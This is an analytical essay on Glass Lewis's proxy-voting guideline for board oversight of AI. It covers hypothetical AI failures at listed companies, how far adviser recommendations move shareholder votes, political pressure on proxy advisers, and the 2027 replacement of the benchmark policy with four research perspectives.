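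The result could be different at a smaller company. A listed robotaxi firm might have annual revenue of $500 million, 30% of it from trips that use freeways. If its cars made the same mistakes and it lost that business for a year, revenue would fall by up to $150 million. Glass Lewis would then have good reason to treat the harm as material, even though the risk to construction workers would be the same in both cases.

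Glass Lewis advises investors, and the stated purpose of its benchmark policy is to promote long-term shareholder value. The AI section is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a company's AI is, especially at very large companies, which can absorb the cost of failures that would ruin a small one.

The environmental and social rule on harm might apply to Alphabet sooner. In Glass Lewis's 2023 edition, the rule covers health and safety risks, and a threat to shareholder value can be enough for it to apply. Repeated safety failures could threaten Waymo's permission to operate well before they visibly affected Alphabet's profits. Glass Lewis would still have to link the danger on the road to the value of Alphabet's shares.

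### A developer with no listed shares

Shareholders of Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta can vote on the directors ultimately responsible for those companies' AI models because both companies are listed. A hypothetical AI developer might instead be owned by its founders, its employees and a few venture capital funds. If criminals used its model to empty thousands of bank accounts and the developer lost $1 billion in lawsuits, the harm would be material and the board might have been careless, but Glass Lewis would have no public proxy statement or public shareholder meeting to analyse. The AI section has no direct effect on such a developer, however powerful its models are.

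The guideline could still affect listed companies that deal with the developer. If a listed bank had connected the model to its customers' accounts and lost $200 million, Glass Lewis could ask how the bank's board oversaw that decision, because the guideline covers companies that use AI as well as those that build it. It is less clear that the guideline would apply to a listed company that only owned part of the developer. The company's stake might lose billions in value, but Glass Lewis would have to read "management of AI technologies" very broadly to include a bad investment.

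If the developer later listed its shares in the United States, the policy would cover its own directors. However, its bylaws might require new shareholders to take any legal claims to private arbitration. This could keep evidence about an AI failure out of court records, one of the few places an outside analyst might find it. Since the 2026 edition, Glass Lewis has checked for such provisions after a company goes public, and may recommend voting against the governance committee chair because of them.

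### Should Glass Lewis wait for harm?

One objection is that a recommendation made after the damage can't prevent it. In the lender's case, 28 months pass between the launch of the model and the first meeting at which shareholders can respond to the fine. By then, rejected applicants have found a loan elsewhere or gone without one.

Waiting for harm also makes accountability depend on luck. If the boards of 100 companies paid no attention to AI, and each company had a 2% chance of a material incident in a given year, on average two boards would face a review that year, even though all 100 were equally careless. A director who understood these odds might reasonably put AI near the bottom of the agenda. The possibility of opposition after an incident gives boards some incentive to prepare, but the incentive is weak when a review is this unlikely and Glass Lewis only "may" recommend votes against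 directors after one.

If Glass Lewis acted before an incident, it would mostly have to judge directors by what their companies write, because it can't attend board meetings. A negligent board might then be rated above a careful one because its company's disclosures were better written. An incident usually produces better evidence, such as a regulator's findings or internal documents that come out in court. Waiting for an incident also spares the many companies whose use of AI is trivial. These seem good reasons for restraint at most companies, but they are less persuasive for a company that develops powerful AI or lets it make decisions about loans, medical care or driving. Glass Lewis could have asked for explicit disclosure at those companies first, much as it started with larger companies on environmental and social oversight.

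The lack of a definition of "material" is easier to defend. A fixed sum would not work, since $100 million is trivial for Alphabet but could bankrupt a small lender. A percentage of profit would be better, but it would miss damage that takes years to appear and could not be applied to a company that makes no profit. Case-by-case judgement also lets Glass Lewis distinguish a board that concealed a problem from one that found, reported and fixed it.

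The drawback is that directors cannot tell in advance how serious an incident must be before Glass Lewis recommends votes against them, and investors cannot easily check whether it treats similar companies alike. Glass Lewis could reduce both problems without setting a numerical threshold by writing a list of examples for AI, similar to ISS's list, which takes up a few lines. It could include: a large fine over automated decisions, a forced withdrawal of a major product, or a settlement with customers harmed by a faulty model.

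## How much the guideline matters, and what replaces it in 2027

There is no publicly known case of Glass Lewis recommending votes against a director because of AI in the 2025 or 2026 proxy season, though there may have been some. Glass Lewis sends its Proxy Papers to paying clients, so outsiders usually learn of a recommendation only if an investor, the company or a journalist makes it public.

Two of Glass Lewis' public reviews of the 2026 season discuss AI, but neither mentions a director who faced opposition over it. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (Glass Lewis, 2026) covers votes on AI at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends* (Castro, Çelikmen and colleagues, 2026) discusses both director elections and AI oversight. Such opposition should be rare anyway, because the rule requires material harm to shareholders. An analyst could also oppose a director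 over the same harm under the older guideline on risk management, without citing the AI section.

Shareholders have shown little interest in telling boards how to organise AI oversight. At Alphabet's 2026 meeting, a proposal to make the audit committee officially responsible for AI won 3.7% of the vote. Alphabet's founders control 52.9% of the votes, so if they opposed the proposal and everyone voted, it won about 8% of the other votes. Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 7.6% in 2026. These results are a poor guide to how shareholders would treat a director after an AI failure. Glass Lewis attributes the low support to investors' reluctance to overrule a board when nobody has identified a clear problem, and a $120 million fine would be a clear problem.

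Companies are disclosing more about AI, but the guideline is probably not the main reason. Castro and colleagues found that about 21% of Russell 1000 companies with meetings in the first half of 2026 had an AI policy, up from around 15% in 2025. Among large companies in continental Europe, the share rose from about one in five to more than half. Glass Lewis introduced the same wording on AI in both places in January 2025, so the guideline can't explain why the share rose so much faster in Europe. The Russell 1000 includes many smaller companies, which may explain part of the difference.

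### How far a recommendation moves the vote

Suppose the chair of the lender's risk committee usually wins 95% support. After the fine, Glass Lewis recommends votes against the chair, and support falls to 70%. Many shareholders read about the fine themselves, however, and without the recommendation the chair might have received 78%. In that case, the recommendation caused 8 points of the 25-point drop, and the other 17 came from shareholders who would have withdrawn their support anyway.

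Most of the available figures mix the two, and the most recent are about ISS. *Staying Alive* (Carter, Carlock and colleagues), an analysis by the consultancy Teneo, compares S&P 500 directors whom ISS opposed in the first half of 2026 with those it supported. The opposed directors received 12.6 percentage points less support on average, down slightly from 13.3 points in 2025. Larcker and Tayan's (2024) review of earlier research cites an 18-point gap for uncontested director elections, also for ISS.

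Glass Lewis's effect is probably smaller, if the law firm Cooley is right that ISS matters more at most companies. Even a loss of 12.6 points would leave a director who normally gets 95% support with 82.4%, and the 17.6% opposition would be below the 20% at which Glass Lewis calls on boards to respond. Directors rarely lose their seats even when they fail to win a majority. Castro and colleagues count 63 US nominees who failed to win majority support in 2026. Only four have left their boards, and boards rejected the resignations of 11 others.

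Researchers can sometimes isolate the influence of a Glass Lewis recommendation by comparing directors just above and below a numerical threshold. A director who attended 74% of meetings is hardly different from one who attended 76%, but Glass Lewis typically opposes only the first. If support differs sharply between the two, the recommendation is the most likely cause. This method will not work for the AI section because Glass Lewis sets no such threshold for material harm.

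Matsusaka and Shu (2022) studied Glass Lewis directly, using more than 6 million votes by 155 mutual fund families between 2004 and 2017. They compared funds that bought its advice with funds that didn't, and funds that had visited EDGAR, the SEC's public database of company filings, with funds that hadn't. Glass Lewis's advice shifted votes in the same direction as reading the filings did, while ISS's advice shifted them in the opposite direction. With a few exceptions, this held for director elections as well as votes on pay and governance.

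This is encouraging for Glass Lewis, since its advice seems to have led funds to vote roughly as they would have after doing their own research. But funds choose their adviser, and a fund that already voted like Glass Lewis had a reason to hire it. Matsusaka and Shu discuss this problem at length but had no random assignment to rule it out. Their data also end more than seven years before the AI section took effect.

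Agreement rates can set an upper limit on an adviser's influence, because an investor who voted the other way wasn't persuaded. Proxy Insight (2017) looked at contentious votes, where at least one adviser had recommended against management. It found that 34% of investor votes matched Glass Lewis's recommendation in 2015 and 30% in 2016, compared with 54% and 51% for ISS. Glass Lewis therefore can't have persuaded more than about a third of investors on those votes, and some of that third would have voted the same way without it.

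Customisation weakens the benchmark further. In *Custom Proxy Voting Advice*, Hu, Malenko and Zytnick (2026) used data from one major, unnamed proxy adviser and found that 80% of funds receive customised advice. This advice differs from the benchmark on more than 20% of ballots, according to ECGI's summary of the research, *Custom Proxy Advice and the Architecture of Shareholder Voice*.

Most of Glass Lewis's clients use custom policies too, but many still follow the benchmark on some items. AI may well be one of those items, because few US investors in the firm's 2025 survey had a fixed rule on it. Glass Lewis's view of an AI failure could therefore influence clients more than its view of a subject on which most of them have firm rules. There is no data to test this yet.

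### The dispute over proxy advisers

Critics think proxy advisers have far too much influence. *Proxy Advisors and Market Power*, a paper from the conservative Manhattan Institute, objects to "robovoting", in which an institution automatically follows an adviser's recommendations. It argues that this hands the institution's fiduciary voting authority to two firms, both owned by private equity, that control more than 90% of the market. Larcker and Tayan cite a count of 114 institutions, managing $5 trillion, whose votes matched ISS's recommendations at least 99.5% of the time. So many institutions are unlikely to have reached almost identical conclusions on thousands of items independently. Some may have studied ISS's policy and deliberately adopted it, though, which would be a less worrying form of robovoting.

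The political complaint is that the advisers use this influence to promote environmental and social causes, including diversity. Glass Lewis disputes that these causes are separate from investors' financial interests. In its 2023 answer to state attorneys general, it argued that subjects such as the makeup of a company's board and workforce can be material.

Glass Lewis responds to concerns about its influence by saying that the vast majority of votes it processes for institutions are linked to tailored policies, and that its job is not to persuade investors to vote in any particular way. It cites a study by the PRI, an investor network, which found that voting decisions involve more than following recommendations. Board Agenda's *Proxy advisers hold less sway over AGM votes than thought* (2023) describes a British report in which most company representatives interviewed said that some investors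 had in effect outsourced their voting. However, the report's voting data showed a weaker correlation with the advisers' recommendations than this would imply. ISS or Glass Lewis had opposed only 1.2% of director appointments in the previous year.

Both sides can be partly right, because a minority of investors who follow an adviser automatically can still decide a close vote. Larcker and Tayan also point out that nobody knows whether the advisers are influential because their recommendations are good.

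The AI section is hard to accuse of political bias because its condition for opposing directors is financial. Its advice to take "ethical considerations" into account in AI frameworks is easier to attack, but Glass Lewis generally does not recommend voting against directors when a company ignores that advice.

State governments acted first. In June 2025 Texas passed SB 2337, which requires proxy advisers to disclose when a recommendation relies on "nonfinancial" factors such as ESG or diversity. ISS and Glass Lewis sued, and a federal judge blocked enforcement in August 2025 and set a trial for February 2026, according to *Glass Lewis To End Benchmark Proxy Voting Policy*, a memo from the law firm Skadden (Breheny, Fox and colleagues, 2025). *2026 Proxy Season*, a review by the advisory firm D.F. King (Ahmadi), reports that the attorneys general of Texas, Florida and Missouri have also investigated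 both firms. Florida later brought an enforcement action under consumer protection and antitrust law, and several states took action against ISS in 2026.

As of mid-2026, the federal government had put pressure on proxy advisers without adopting a major new rule. A federal appeals court had already limited the SEC's power to regulate voting advice under its proxy solicitation rules. In December 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14366, which directs the SEC, the Federal Trade Commission and the Labor Department to review how the government regulates proxy advisers. The Labor Department then issued guidance on when an adviser might count as a fiduciary, with stricter legal duties, under ERISA, the federal law on private pension plans. Law360's *DOJ Pulls ISS Letter, Signals Possible Antitrust Enforcement* reports that the Justice Department's antitrust division withdrew a 1987 letter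 in which it had said it would not act against ISS.

Two clients, JP Morgan and Wells Fargo, announced in January 2026 that they would step back from using proxy advisers and rely on internal AI-powered voting platforms, Ahmadi reports. Large index fund managers have become more cautious because, under 2025 SEC staff guidance, an investor that makes its support for a director conditional on the company adopting its views may have to file a longer and more demanding ownership report. A fund manager can still tell a company that it cares about AI oversight, but it takes a legal risk if it adds that it will oppose the committee chair unless the company publishes an AI policy.

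### The 2026 edition and the end of the benchmark policy

Glass Lewis put the AI and cybersecurity rules under a shared heading in the 2026 edition but did not merge them. *Glass Lewis Publishes 2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines* (Bell, Gartland and Grasso, 2026) lists the main revisions to other parts of the guidelines. Glass Lewis changed its method for comparing executives' pay with company performance, added the policy on mandatory arbitration, and clarified its positions on subjects such as shareholder rights and supermajority votes.

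Glass Lewis announced in October 2025 that the 2027 season would be the benchmark's last. It says that by 2028 every client will receive voting advice based on either the client's own custom policy or a thematic policy the client has chosen. Its existing thematic policies include one for investors concerned about climate change and one for Catholic institutions.

Glass Lewis's stated reasons, quoted in Zarb's *Glass Lewis Abandons Benchmark Voting Policies*, are that advances in technology, especially AI, have made highly customised voting practical and that investors increasingly disagree about fiduciary duty, engagement with companies and sustainability. Both reasons are credible given how many clients already use custom policies. Breheny and colleagues suggest that the decision is also partly a response to political pressure, since a firm with no house view is harder to accuse of bias.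 Glass Lewis made two other concessions to its critics at the same time. It promised to refuse paid consulting work from companies on voting issues and to register with the SEC as an investment adviser by the end of 2026, which would let the agency examine its work.

The benchmark still applies to the 2027 season. In August 2026 Glass Lewis expected to publish the 2027 edition in early October with only limited revisions, according to Cooley's *Glass Lewis Outlines Coming “Multi-Perspective Research” Framework*. The AI section therefore probably remains for one more year, but how that edition treats it is unknown.

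### Four perspectives and no stated position on AI

From September 2027, Glass Lewis plans to replace its single benchmark view with four research perspectives. Wilson Sonsini gives their original names, and Goodwin's *Glass Lewis Announces Multi-Perspective Framework* (2026) reproduces part of the 26 August 2026 message to clients in which Glass Lewis renamed them. The table pairs the old and new names by their order in the two lists.

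| Original name | Name since August 2026 | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Management-aligned | Business Fundamentals | Flexible on governance if the board and management have produced strong shareholder returns |
| Governance fundamentals | Foundational Governance | Treats core governance standards as essential |
| Active owner | Global Stewardship | Adds scrutiny of sustainability risks that are financially material |
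| Sustainability | Sustainability Focused | Adds scrutiny of sustainability risks that could become material over a long period or across many companies |

None of these descriptions mentions AI, and it is not known how each perspective will treat AI oversight. Glass Lewis told clients that, starting in September 2026, they could comment on a consultation paper and a detailed comparison, so the content may change before the launch.

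The descriptions allow some guesses about how each approach would treat the lender with the discriminatory model. An analyst using Business Fundamentals might support the whole board despite the fine if the share price had doubled in five years. Under Foundational Governance, the risk committee's five-month delay would probably count against its longer-serving members if Glass Lewis treats risk oversight as a core standard. Global Stewardship could lead to the same result if discrimination by an AI model counts as a sustainability risk.

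The Sustainability Focused perspective could matter most in a case like Waymo's. A safety failure that costs Alphabet almost nothing this year "could become" material, and a pension fund that owns shares in hundreds of companies may care about damage to public trust in all driverless cars. The benchmark's AI rule applies only after harm has happened, so this perspective might support action much earlier.

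Glass Lewis may soon have more data for the two perspectives that deal with sustainability. *Glass Lewis and Clarity AI merge, with Madrid as their AI centre* (Dina, 2026) reports that the merger combines Glass Lewis's voting research with Clarity AI's sustainability data and technology. However, better data would not settle whether poor oversight of AI counts as a sustainability risk.

The perspectives will inform clients' decisions, but each client's own policy will determine the recommendation it receives. The software that applies these policies can easily check whether a company discloses board oversight of AI. Deciding whether the board responded sufficiently to a failure requires judgement, so a client that wants to keep the present AI rule may have to ask for those cases to be referred to its own staff.

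Some clients may prefer a simpler, stricter rule. One pension fund could instruct Glass Lewis to oppose the governance committee chair at every large company that discloses no board oversight of AI, even if nothing has gone wrong. Another could leave AI out of its policy. A director could then face opposite recommendations from the same firm at the same meeting, and would not know why unless the two funds had published their policies.
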